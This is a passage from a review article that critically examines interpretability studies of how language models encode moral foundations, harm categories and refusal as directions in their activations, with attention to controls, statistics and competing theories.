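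| Six non-moral concepts | One shared set | 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

These figures are for layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B. The moral mean is 0.24 here instead of 0.26 because it is an average over resampled training sets, which contain repeats and so give noisier directions.

The result of 0.013 is the evidence that the method does not create the moral component. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the method cannot be creating it because 0.26 is far below 0.53, but a smaller number could still be partly an artifact. The 0.53 shows how large an artifact the matched partners avoid. Any study that contrasts every foundation with the same neutral text risks a similar artifact.

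He also describes the moral cosine as about 20 times the non-moral one. This ratio is unstable because the non-moral cosine is so close to zero. His data are consistent with a non-moral value anywhere from 0.005 to 0.020, which would make the ratio anything from 13 to 52. The difference between the two means is more informative, at 0.22 with a range from 0.20 to 0.24.

From this difference he concludes that the shared component is "moral-specific" relative to the non-moral concepts. But those concepts are unrelated, whereas cruelty, cheating and betrayal are all kinds of wrongdoing. Any family of related concepts might share a direction, even with a matched partner for every sentence. Six kinds of sport probably would. Without measurements on such a family, we cannot tell whether 0.26 is high, low or ordinary for members of one category. The control also doesn't rule out that the shared component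 reflects something else that moral sentences tend to have and their partners lack, such as conflict between people. Reblitz-Richardson names emotional charge as the main rival explanation but did not test it.

### Why "five dimensions" adds little

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer of all three models, meaning that five principal components are needed to account for 90% of the variation among the directions. Five is the highest value this method can give, so the result is weaker evidence for several moral quantities than it may seem. The analysis first subtracts the average of the six directions, and six points can spread out around their average in at most five dimensions, just as three points can spread out in at most two.

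Six random directions also give the maximum count of five. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, they are almost perpendicular, so their variation divides about equally among five components. Each component accounts for about 20%, and four account for only about 80%, so the count includes all five. The count was also five at the first checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, before the model had learned anything.

He accepts that the count cannot distinguish integration from isolation, but he is wrong to maintain that it rules out collapse. If every pair of directions has the same cosine c, subtracting the average leaves only their differences. A higher c shrinks all the differences by the same factor, so five components still account for 20% of the variance each whether c is 0, 0.26 or 0.99. The evidence against collapse is the size of the cosines. A count below five would have shown only that the foundations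 differ from one another mainly along a few axes.

Another figure comes from the same kind of analysis without subtracting the average. The first principal component then accounts for 38% of the six directions in layers 6 to 15, compared with about 18% for six random directions. This looks like separate evidence for a shared axis, but it follows from the mean cosine. Take k directions of length 1, each pair with cosine c, and let **t** be their sum. Any one direction **u** satisfies

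**u** · **t** = 1 + (k − 1)c,

because it has a product of 1 with itself and c with each of the others. Adding this up over all k directions gives the squared length of **t**, which is k[1 + (k − 1)c]. The share of **u**'s squared length that lies along **t** is therefore

(**u** · **t**)² / ‖**t**‖² = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k.

For positive c, **t** points along the first principal component. With k = 6 and c = 0.26, the share is 2.3/6, or 0.38, which is what Reblitz-Richardson observed. With c = 0 it is 1/6, or 0.17, because each direction makes up a sixth of the sum even when the directions have nothing in common. He checked the formula against all three sets of directions in his control experiments, and it was correct to within 0.01, so he treats the 38% as another way of expressing the mean cosine.

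### Virtues or violations

The shared component can contain moral valence only if the moral sentences describe more violations than virtues, or the reverse. If the two are evenly mixed, valence averages out and moral relevance remains.

Reblitz-Richardson does not specify the mix. The example pair in his companion paper contrasts a betrayal with a greeting, which suggests violations, but one pair out of 240 is weak evidence. His software toolkit, *DeepSteer*, also contains sentences that affirm a norm, such as "Protecting children from abuse is essential", but as sample training data, not as sentences for a probe. He calls the shared component "moral salience", which fits relevance better than valence, but his measurements don't distinguish the two.

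The mix could also differ between foundations, and that would distort the individual cosines. In the toy model with a relevance axis **r**, a good–bad axis **g** and a separate axis **d**ₖ for each foundation, let p be the average polarity of a foundation's sentences, from −1 if all are violations to +1 if all are virtues. The contrast with neutral text leaves **r** + p**g** + **d**ₖ, and the cosine between foundations i and j is

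(1 + pᵢpⱼ) / √[(2 + pᵢ²)(2 + pⱼ²)].

| Sentences for foundation i | Sentences for foundation j | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| All violations | All violations | 0.67 |
| Even mix | Even mix | 0.50 |
| All violations | Even mix | 0.41 |
| All violations | All virtues | 0 |

The model represents the foundations identically in all four rows, so two foundations could look close or distant just because of how many good deeds the generator wrote for each.

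A researcher could test whether the shared component is moral relevance or badness by averaging the six directions and scoring new sentences along the result. Violations should score higher than neutral sentences in either case. Virtues should also score higher than neutral sentences if the component is moral relevance, but lower if it is badness.

### A second set of sentences

To check whether the geometry depended on his own sentences, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis in OLMo-2 7B with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which the political scientist Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. For each of the six foundations, he used the five vignettes that survey respondents had most often assigned to that foundation.

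*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes the vignettes as 132 accounts of behavior that violates a moral foundation, such as a woman refusing to stand when the judge enters a courtroom. *Contextualized moral inference* (2020) also classifies all 132 as negative. The component shared by directions derived from these vignettes can therefore reflect badness as well as moral relevance.

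The mean cosine between the six vignette directions was 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Values in this range would be expected even if the foundations had nothing in common, because Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the same neutral baseline from all six. In his own control, directions computed this way for unrelated concepts had a cosine of 0.53. He nevertheless treats the positive sign as a replication and attributes the high values to the small number of vignettes.

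The small sample probably doesn't explain the high cosines, because independent errors in the six averages would lower them. Only errors common to all six directions could raise them, and the obvious source of such errors is the shared baseline. The form of the vignettes may also contribute. The courtroom example begins "You see a woman", and if the baseline sentences are written differently, that difference in style becomes part of every direction.

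He also compared the directions from the two datasets, using the difference in means for both. At layer 12, the cosine between the two versions of each foundation's direction was:

| Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the two datasets do share something, but not much. With this method, the directions for different foundations within his own dataset had a mean cosine of 0.41 at the layer he displays. On average, then, directions for different foundations from the same dataset were more alike than directions for the same foundation from different datasets. The choice of sentences seems to affect a direction more than the choice of foundation does, although the shared baseline and the small number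 of vignettes both exaggerate the contrast.

The alignment could also come entirely from the shared component. If both datasets pick up some general moral or emotional quality, care in one will align with fairness in the other as well as with care. Reblitz-Richardson reports only the matching pairs. Showing that the specific parts carry over would require care in one dataset to align better with care in the other than with the other five foundations.

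### How the geometry develops in pretraining

Ai2 saved copies of OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps from the start of training to step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson trained the six probes on each of the 37 copies and averaged the cosines over layers 6 to 15.

| Training step | Mean cosine | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
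| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

He interprets the figures as two phases, in which the model first acquires a shared moral component and the foundation directions then slowly move apart. The fully trained model, with a mean of about 0.26, fits the same trend. On this account, the model learns to distinguish moral texts from others before it learns to distinguish which foundation a text concerns.

The first phase is hard to interpret because a fall in probe noise would by itself raise the cosines. At step 0 the probes are guessing, so their directions are mostly noise, and their cosines are near zero even if the underlying directions share a component. The noise falls as accuracy rises. The cosine and accuracy also rise almost together, although Reblitz-Richardson writes that the geometry sets well before accuracy levels off. By step 2,000 the cosine had completed about 89% of its climb to the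 peak at step 5,000, and accuracy about 78%.

The later decline is better evidence of a change in the model, because less noise would raise the cosines, not lower them. But the decline is only 0.05, and it comes from probes with one fixed random seed. In an earlier run without a fixed seed, the cosines jumped spuriously between 0.28 and 0.38, a range twice the size of the decline. Repeating the measurement with several seeds would show whether the decline is real. The saved copies also cover only about 76 billion tokens, while the finished model had processed about 2.2 trillion, so almost all of its training lies between the last two points of the trend.

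### One family of models

All of these results come from models built by one laboratory. Reblitz-Richardson describes the three models' training data as comparable, so they could share a geometry because they learned from similar text. But he notes in another companion paper, *Output Dilution* (2026), that OLMoE and OLMo-2 differ in architecture, data mixture, training settings and length of training. The cosines are nearly the same despite these differences, which makes them less likely to depend on a detail of one training run. He ran the non-moral control only on OLMo-2 1B, however, so the evidence that the method does not create the shared component is indirect for the other two models.

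Studies of other model families do not fill the gap. Yu and colleagues examined 14 models from four other families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they contrasted every foundation with the same convention vignettes, so a positive cosine between the foundation directions would be ambiguous. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a comparable arrangement, distinct directions inside a shared subspace, in 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. But those directions represent ethical theories such as utilitarianism and deontology, and a model could organize these theories this way without doing the same for cruelty and cheating.

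## Which foundations lie close together

Moral foundations theory puts care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Neither the OLMo models nor the 14 models that Yu and colleagues examined clearly show this grouping, and the results of the two studies seem to differ on where sanctity belongs. A third study reports a hierarchy that fits the theory. Each study measured the closeness of the foundations differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

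### Scoring Reddit posts with directions from vignettes

Yu and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and later extended the work to 14 models. These are the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, Mistral-7B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions.

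Yu and colleagues compute each foundation's direction by contrasting its vignettes with the convention vignettes. The vignettes are all short sentences in the same style, so the directions might work only on similar text. The researchers therefore test them on ordinary writing.

Yu and colleagues use the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, a set of posts that human annotators labelled by foundation. They keep only posts with a single label that the annotators were confident about. The model receives each post without its label, and the post's score is the projection **v** · **h** of its last-token activation on the foundation's direction. If the care direction works on Reddit, care posts should score higher than a baseline set of posts, which they describe in some places as social-norm posts and in others as non-moral ones.

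They measure the gap between the two sets of scores with the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance by which the points in one set must move along the line to land on the points in the other, using the cheapest way of matching them up. When both sets contain n posts, the cheapest way is to match the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on:

W₁ = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n,

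where the a's and b's are the two sets of scores in increasing order. Activations tend to get longer in later layers, and their length also differs between models, so raw distances are not comparable. Yu and colleagues therefore divide by σ, the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within each set:

W̃ = W₁ / σ, where σ = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}.

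Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. If three baseline posts score 1, 2 and 3 and three care posts score 2, 3 and 4, then W₁ and σ are both 1. The standardized distance W̃ is therefore also 1, which means the care posts score one standard deviation higher than the baseline posts.

### Separation from the baseline

Yu and colleagues found separation in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, with W̃ between 0.16 and 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average (0.59) and the highest single value, which was for sanctity. Across the base models, authority separated best (median 0.39) and loyalty worst (0.24).

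These gaps are modest. Yu and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post. Random scoring would give 0.5. All 35 combinations exceed 0.55, but the median for loyalty is only 0.56. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, the curves would overlap by 72% at a W̃ of 0.71 and by 94% at a W̃ of 0.16.

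Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because for each combination Yu and colleagues discard every layer where the foundation posts score lower than the baseline, then report the largest W̃ among the rest. If a direction were useless and each set contained 200 posts, sampling error would typically push the gap at a given layer about 0.1 above or below zero. The largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 0.2, more than the weakest reported result. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on half the posts and measuring the gap on the other half would remove it. Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other measures of separation, but they used the same selected layers, so this doesn't address the problem.

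The discarded layers also matter, because a direction that represented a foundation consistently would not reverse. In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, a third of the layers are reversed on average. Fairness and sanctity point the wrong way in the final layers, where the separation peaks, and loyalty stays near zero. The larger Qwen2.5 models reverse often in their middle layers.

However, the test probably understates what the models encode. It measures whether a direction found using one-sentence vignettes carries over to Reddit posts, and a probe trained on the posts might do much better. The labels are also hard to predict from the text. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 16,123 Reddit comments that people had labelled by foundation. GPT-4's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1,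 was only 0.53 for care.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the 35 results that base models encode all five foundations as "separable, foundation-specific directions". But, as with the accuracy of probes trained against neutral text, the results would look the same if a model had only a single axis for moral relevance, because every kind of moral post would score above non-moral posts on it. The values could still differ between foundations, since people may write about loyalty in less obviously moral terms than about authority. To show that a direction is specific to care, researchers would need to show that care posts score higher on it than other moral posts do.

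### Distances between foundations

Comparisons between foundations are a better test. For each pair, such as sanctity and authority, Yu and colleagues describe projecting posts onto a direction that contrasts the two, and they report the standardized distance between posts with one label and posts with the other. Because such a contrast cancels moral relevance, an axis for moral relevance alone could not separate the posts. (Their methods section describes a different calculation, with each foundation's own direction, but the published matrices give a single number for each pair and fit the first description better.)

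Loyalty and authority lie very close together in all 14 models. The distance between them ranges from 0.06 in Mistral-7B-Instruct to 0.27 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Sanctity is far from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, usually with the largest distances in the matrix. The exceptions are the two versions of Qwen3-30B. In the instruction-tuned version, sanctity is only 0.19 from care.

The table translates some of these distances into more familiar quantities, on the assumption that both sets of scores have the same bell-shaped spread.

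| Comparison | W̃ | Overlap of the two curves | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06 | 98% | 0.52 |
| Loyalty and authority, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.27 | 89% | 0.58 |
| Sanctity and authority, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 68% | 0.72 |

For each pair of foundations, Yu and colleagues again chose the layer that best separated the two with the correct sign. This selection favours large distances, so small ones are stronger evidence that two foundations lie close together than large ones are that they lie far apart. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, even the best layer barely distinguishes loyalty posts from authority posts.

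A small distance doesn't prove that the model represents the two foundations identically. Reddit users may discuss them together, as when someone calls a soldier who disobeyed orders a traitor, and the annotators then had to choose one label. The contrast between the vignettes may also not carry over to Reddit. When the distance is large, the direction could be tracking subject matter, since sanctity posts may be about sex and disease while authority posts are about police and parents.

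Yu and colleagues conclude that language models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions". In their appendix, however, they write of loyalty and authority that "No model in our panel encodes these two foundations as well-separated directions". The two statements are hard to reconcile if the irreducible dimensions are the five foundations. In the appendix they also propose a coarser division, which they call a four-way split although it has three groups: care, sanctity, and fairness, loyalty and authority together.

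The claim that the foundations are multiple is easier to defend than the claim that they are irreducible, but the distances do not fully establish either. If the foundations differed only in their position on one line, such as severity, then for any three of them the largest distance would roughly equal the sum of the other two. Care, authority and sanctity could not fit on a line if they were all about equally far from one another. Yu and colleagues publish the distance matrices but do not make this check, and they describe care and sanctity as "anchors" with the other three foundations in the middle, which is compatible with a line. Separate directions can also be interchangeable in use, as *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found for ethical theories.

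One proposed explanation is that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together because pretraining and later alignment training both reward compliance. Alignment training may bring the three closer together. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, no two of them are more than 0.29 apart. But alignment training can't be the main reason that loyalty and authority nearly merge, because they also nearly merge in all seven base models. The text the models learned from is a more likely source. Atari and colleagues found that people's questionnaire scores for loyalty and authority are also correlated.

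### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning changes how well the foundations separate from the baseline, and the effect varies by model. Yu and colleagues compare each base model with its tuned version at the layer where the base model separated best. Tuning raised W̃ for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. It lowered W̃ for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34, and made little difference in Llama-3.1 70B.

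This comparison favours the base models because it uses the layer where each one did best. Even if tuning only shuffled the values between layers, the tuned version would tend to look worse at that layer. This may explain some of the decline in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the increases in Llama and Mistral occurred despite it.

The clearest effect of instruction tuning is on reversals, the layers where foundation posts score below the baseline. Their share fell from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1 8B and from 25% to 3% in the 70B version. The change was much smaller in the other model families. Since the base models already show some separation, Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reshapes moral directions that pretraining created.

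### Grouping in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson grouped his six foundation directions by applying Ward's method, a standard clustering procedure, to the angles between them. The method starts with each foundation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, producing a tree. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, loyalty and authority merge first, and liberty joins them. Care then merges with fairness, and sanctity joins the larger cluster.

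No layer of any of the three models produces the theory's two groups. Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity pair most consistently, sharing a cluster at 10 of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B. He suggests that both concern protecting something, whether people from harm or sacred things from degradation. This is also the most stable pairing in OLMoE, and it persisted when he changed how he generated the neutral sentences.

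He doesn't specify where he cuts the tree, which affects how striking 10 out of 16 is. If the cut leaves two clusters of three foundations, a random arrangement puts any given pair together 40% of the time, or 47% if the clusters have two and four. The observed 63% is not far above that, especially since care and sanctity are the pair most often clustered together, out of 15 possible pairs, and neighbouring layers are not independent. If the cut leaves three clusters of two, the chance rate is only 20%, and the result is more impressive.

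Sanctity stands apart in most of the other models, and the underlying cosines here fit that finding better than the clusters, which pair sanctity with care. At layer 7, care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the other five foundations, at 0.23 and 0.24, compared with 0.26 for fairness, 0.27 for liberty and 0.29 for both loyalty and authority. Care and sanctity are therefore the two outliers, as in Yu and colleagues' division. Fairness, loyalty and authority are relatively close, with pairwise cosines of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.33. Because clustering must put every foundation in some cluster, care and sanctity may end up together at some layers mainly because the other four have already merged.

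Loyalty and authority are the closest pair in this comparison, though it uses only one layer of one model, OLMo-2 1B, and the differences are small. The two foundations also nearly merge in all 14 of the other models, even though the texts, contrasts and measures differ, so their closeness is the best-supported result about any pair.

### Testing the individualizing and binding groups

To test the theory's grouping directly, Reblitz-Richardson takes the average cosine between foundations in the same group and subtracts the average cosine between foundations in different groups. He then calculates the same difference for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. The p-value is the share of all divisions whose difference is at least as large as that of the theory's division.

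There are only 10 such divisions, so p cannot be lower than 0.10, even if the theory's division is the best one. Researchers usually require p below 0.05. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this limit and says his result does not support the grouping but is not evidence against it either. The observed values are still well above the minimum, ranging from 0.40 to 0.80 across the layers of OLMo-2 1B and from 0.30 to 0.90 in OLMo-2 7B. Splitting some foundations into finer categories would make the test usable, because eight categories can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers the minimum p to about 0.03.

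At layer 7, the cosines average 0.265 within the theory's groups and 0.260 between them. The theory's division ranks fourth of the 10 divisions, so p = 0.40.

The result depends heavily on liberty, which the theory groups with care and fairness but which lies closer to loyalty and authority in this model. Many studies use only the original five foundations, which do not include liberty. Without it, the remaining cosines fit the theory much better.

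| Foundations included | Division | Mean cosine within groups | Mean cosine between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Care, fairness, liberty / loyalty, authority, sanctity | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| Five | Care, fairness / loyalty, authority, sanctity | 0.283 | 0.242 |
| Five | Care, sanctity / fairness, loyalty, authority | 0.285 | 0.240 |

Five foundations can also be divided in 10 ways, into a group of two and a group of three. The theory's division ranks second, just behind one that puts care and sanctity together. The cosines are rounded to two decimal places, so the order of the top two means little. A researcher using five foundations could easily report that this model partly fits the theory, while one using six would report that it does not.

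Fairness lies closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models Yu and colleagues tested, which also counts against the theory's grouping. They note that the grouping varies between human cultures too, and they do not treat these distances as a test of how well the theory describes human morality.

### A study that reports the predicted hierarchy

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025) reach a different conclusion in the preprint *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*. They found that a linear classifier could decode the foundations from the activations of several mid-sized language models, most accurately in the middle layers. They also report a "hierarchical moral geometry consistent with Moral Foundations Theory" and a match between the middle layers and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain.

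The evidence for the hierarchy comes from representational similarity analysis. A researcher records the model's activation for each text, measures how much the activations differ for every pair of texts, and puts the results in a table with a row and a column for each text. The researcher then builds a second table of the differences a theory predicts. These might be 0 for two texts about the same foundation, 1 for texts about different foundations in the same group, and 2 for texts from different groups. A high correlation between the two tables suggests that the model's geometry fits the theory.

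A correlation of this kind can be high even if the groups don't exist. Suppose a model has five separate foundations and no groups, so that two texts differ by 0 if they share a foundation and by 1 otherwise. With equal and large numbers of texts for each foundation, the correlation with the theory's table is about 0.83, entirely because texts about the same foundation resemble each other, which the theory also predicts. To test the grouping, a researcher would have to leave out pairs of texts about the same foundation and check whether care still resembles fairness more than it resembles loyalty. This effect could explain the disagreement if Karami and colleagues compared the models using a full table that included those pairs.

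The settings of the texts may also affect which foundations look close. Similarity analysis normally compares activations for whole texts, so a shared setting counts as similarity. Stories about betrayal and disobedience both tend to involve teams, armies or employers, which could make loyalty and authority look like a group for reasons unrelated to moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the activations for a neutral sentence on the same topic from those for each moral sentence, which removes much of the setting's effect. Yu and colleagues subtract the activations for one foundation's vignettes from those for another's, which cancels only the settings the two share.

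Two other explanations, the method for finding a direction and the choice of layer, look unlikely. Reblitz-Richardson's six directions don't form the theory's groups whether he uses probe weights or the difference in means, and he found no such grouping in the middle layers or any others. However, both checks used OLMo models, and other models might behave differently.

Choosing the categories in advance also limits what a similarity analysis can show. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) used this kind of analysis in a brain-imaging study of harm and purity violations. They compared it to supervised learning, in which a researcher supplies the labels, and cautioned that it could not directly show how the brain organizes violations by itself. The same limit applies to language models. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the moral activations of OLMo-2 7B without labels, the clusters barely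 matched the foundations, with a best agreement score of 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Karami and colleagues also report perpendicular dimensions in the activations that correspond to individual foundations and to higher-level groups of them. They used partial least squares correlation, which finds the combinations of activations that vary most closely with a set of labels. This method always produces perpendicular dimensions, so the perpendicularity is not evidence that the model represents the foundations separately.

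### The match with brain data

Comparisons between brains and language models on moral tasks are recent. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) described itself as the first to measure the similarity. It also tested whether training models on brain scans would make their activations more brain-like on new data, and found that it did not.

The match that Karami and colleagues report is more encouraging, but it could arise without separate foundations. The posterior cingulate cortex responds to moral violations in general. In the brain-imaging study by Hopp and colleagues, activity there distinguished moral from non-moral judgments whichever foundation a story violated, according to UC Santa Barbara, whose researchers took part. If the texts included both moral and non-moral stories, a model with a single axis for moral relevance would match this region to some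 extent. Topic and wording could also contribute to a match, because the brain and the model respond to the same texts.

Karami and colleagues found that the middle layers predict how wrong people judge an act to be, but a single axis of badness common to all the foundations could also explain that result. The evidence for several foundations would be stronger if the same kinds of violation were most alike in the brain and in the model, measured only on moral stories that people consider equally wrong.

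## Whether harm and fairness come apart

Harm and fairness test the two theories more sharply than any other pair of concerns. Schein and Gray treat unfairness as a kind of perceived harm. In moral foundations theory, care and fairness have separate evolutionary origins but both belong to the individualizing group, so the theory predicts two distinct but close directions. The measured directions are distinct but not especially close, and in most models fairness lies nearer to authority than to harm.

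### Fairness between care and authority

In OLMo-2 1B, the cosine between care and fairness at layer 7 is 0.26, the same as the average over all 15 pairs of foundations. Fairness is the nearest foundation to care, but care is the third nearest to fairness, after loyalty and authority (both 0.29). That 0.03 gap means little, because the average of all 15 pairs varied over a range that wide when Reblitz-Richardson resampled his sentences, and a single pair is noisier than an average.

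A harm-based theory can predict more than closeness between the foundations' directions. Suppose the care direction represents harm itself, and every other foundation's direction combines harm, with weight a, and a part of its own. Care then has a cosine of a with every other foundation, and the others have a cosine of a² with one another. Because a is less than 1, care should be closer to the other foundations than they are to one another. At layer 7, the ten pairs that exclude care have a mean cosine of 0.28, which implies that a is about 0.53. The five pairs that include care should therefore average about 0.53, but they average 0.23.

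Schein and Gray could reply that sentences about care describe only one variety of harm, mainly injury and distress, and that all six foundations have perceived harm in common. That would be consistent with the cosines. But researchers could then no longer use the care direction as a measure of harm, and they would need separate evidence that the shared component represents perceived harm rather than badness or moral relevance.

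The pattern is clearer in the models that Yu and colleagues tested, where fairness lies closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14. The two exceptions are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, so the pattern holds in six of the seven base models. These results are not independent, because Yu and colleagues used the same vignettes and Reddit posts for every model, and any oddity in those texts would affect all the results. Even if the base models were independent and each had an even chance of showing the pattern, six or more of the seven would show it about 6% of the time.

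Fairness is also the least reliable foundation in some of the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores of fairness posts partly overlap with the social-norm baseline, while care and sanctity posts separate well from it. The fairness direction reverses at some layers of this model and of the base version of Llama-3.1 70B, although the other four foundations behave consistently in both. These models may represent unfairness much like a breach of convention, such as bad manners. Alternatively, the vignettes and posts may cover different kinds of unfairness, if the vignettes mostly describe cheating and the posts are mostly complaints about inequality.

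### Shared vocabulary or compliance

A model could place fairness and authority near each other because the same words surround both in text. Courts, schools and employers, for example, give orders and also hand out rewards and punishments. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the closeness to training that rewards compliance.

Pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token, so a base model can learn to associate fairness with obedience only from text whose writers make that association. This makes the compliance explanation hard to distinguish from the vocabulary explanation in base models. As with loyalty and authority, alignment training can't be the main cause, because most base models already show the pattern.

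Some finer-grained evidence also favours the vocabulary explanation. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few active features, each with its own narrow direction. They picked the features closest to each foundation's direction and had the language model GPT-5.1 describe the web texts that activated each feature most strongly. Authority features responded to government regulation, national leaders and the founding of institutions, and a fairness feature in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to corporate responsibility and business ethics. Care features responded to physical suffering, emotional distress and bullying. So few features are weak evidence, but in this sample the fairness and authority features both respond to language about organizations, while the care features mostly do not.

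The OLMo results support the same conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson used matched neutral sentences, which should cancel much of the effect of institutional vocabulary, and found fairness only marginally closer to authority than to care. The comparison is loose because both the models and the measures differ.

Researchers could test the two explanations with new sentences that describe unfairness without mentioning institutions, such as a boy taking the bigger slice of cake, and disobedience without mentioning rules or officials, such as a girl ignoring her grandmother. The closeness should largely disappear in these sentences if shared vocabulary explains it. If the model has instead learned to value compliance, the closeness should remain and be stronger after alignment training.

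A more direct test would use unfair orders. Suppose an official tells a clerk to reject every applicant from one village, and the clerk obeys in one version of the story and refuses in another. A model that represents fairness as compliance should score the refusal as more unfair. If the model merely associates the two topics, it should give both versions similar scores, since they share nearly all their words. A model that represents fairness well should score the obedience as more unfair.

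### Directions for different kinds of harm

Safety researchers have compared how instruction-tuned models represent many kinds of harm, including some that resemble cheating. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used ten requests of each kind, with ten everyday instructions as the safe contrast. They took activations from the model's attention components, which carry information between tokens and add it to the residual stream.

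A single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probe directions at every layer except the second to last. If the probes' weight vectors have similar lengths, this implies a mean cosine of about 0.95, which would count as a collapse on Reblitz-Richardson's scale. At first glance, the probe directions for scams and hate seem nearly the same.

The design probably explains much of this. All 55 probes used the same ten safe instructions, and a shared contrast set can make even unrelated concepts look alike. The harmful requests also came from one dataset and the safe ones from another, so every probe could rely on the same difference in style.

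The choice of categories is another reason for doubt. Five of the 55 concern financial advice, such as tax planning and retirement planning, which few people would call harmful in the way racial hate is. If those five directions were perpendicular to the other 50, no single direction could account for more than about 91% of the total. At least some of the five must therefore lie close to the directions for hate and weapons, which suggests that the 55 directions share something other than harm.

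Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Mean accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so information that distinguishes these requests from safe ones also lies outside the dominant direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a more concentrated signal from a similar test in 12 models. The results may differ because a probe can separate two datasets by many differences in style, and removing one direction leaves the others. Neither test shows whether harm and cheating have separate directions.

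Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the shared contrast set by using 100 matched pairs for each of 11 categories of harm. One fraud pair contrasts a request to claim someone else's tax refund using a stolen ID with a request for help filing one's own. The models were Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

For each category, Park and colleagues computed a difference in means, **c**. They computed a general harm direction, **g**, from pairs drawn about equally from all the categories, and subtracted the general part from the category's vector:

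**r** = **c** − (**c** · **g**)**g**.

The remainder, **r**, is perpendicular to general harm. It might represent a specific kind of harm or only a topic, such as money. To find out which, they steered the models by adding **r** to the activations of a harmless instruction, then asked whether the instruction could cause harm. They gave every category's remainder the same strength within each model, so a weak effect is not just due to a short vector.

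The remainders for adult content and for a merged category of hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised the share of harmless instructions that the model classified as harmful by 60.6 percentage points. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. Economic harm and fraud were among the five categories with little or no effect. The 11 categories ranked similarly across the models, with pairwise rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

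These findings are the harm account's best support on this pair. Fraud is the category closest to cheating, and once the general harm component is removed, the rest of the fraud direction does little to make the models judge a request harmful. We would expect this if models represent cheating as ordinary harm plus a subject matter. But Park and colleagues asked the models only about harm. The rest of the fraud direction could still represent unfairness, which could be tested by asking the models whether the instruction was unfair. The fraud and economic categories also consist largely of scams, thefts and counterfeits, which are both harmful and unfair because the victims lose money. The hate category doesn't separate discrimination from violence either, because it includes racial hate, gender-based violence and terrorism.

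Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so their directions may include a tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a harmfulness direction makes a model judge harmless instructions harmful, while steering along a separate refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing that judgment. In the Qwen results, effects on harm judgments and refusals also differed. The hate remainder had a large effect on judgments of harm but produced refusals only 1.0% of the time, while the remainder for illegal activity raised those judgments by only 5.1 points but produced refusals 7.1% of the time.

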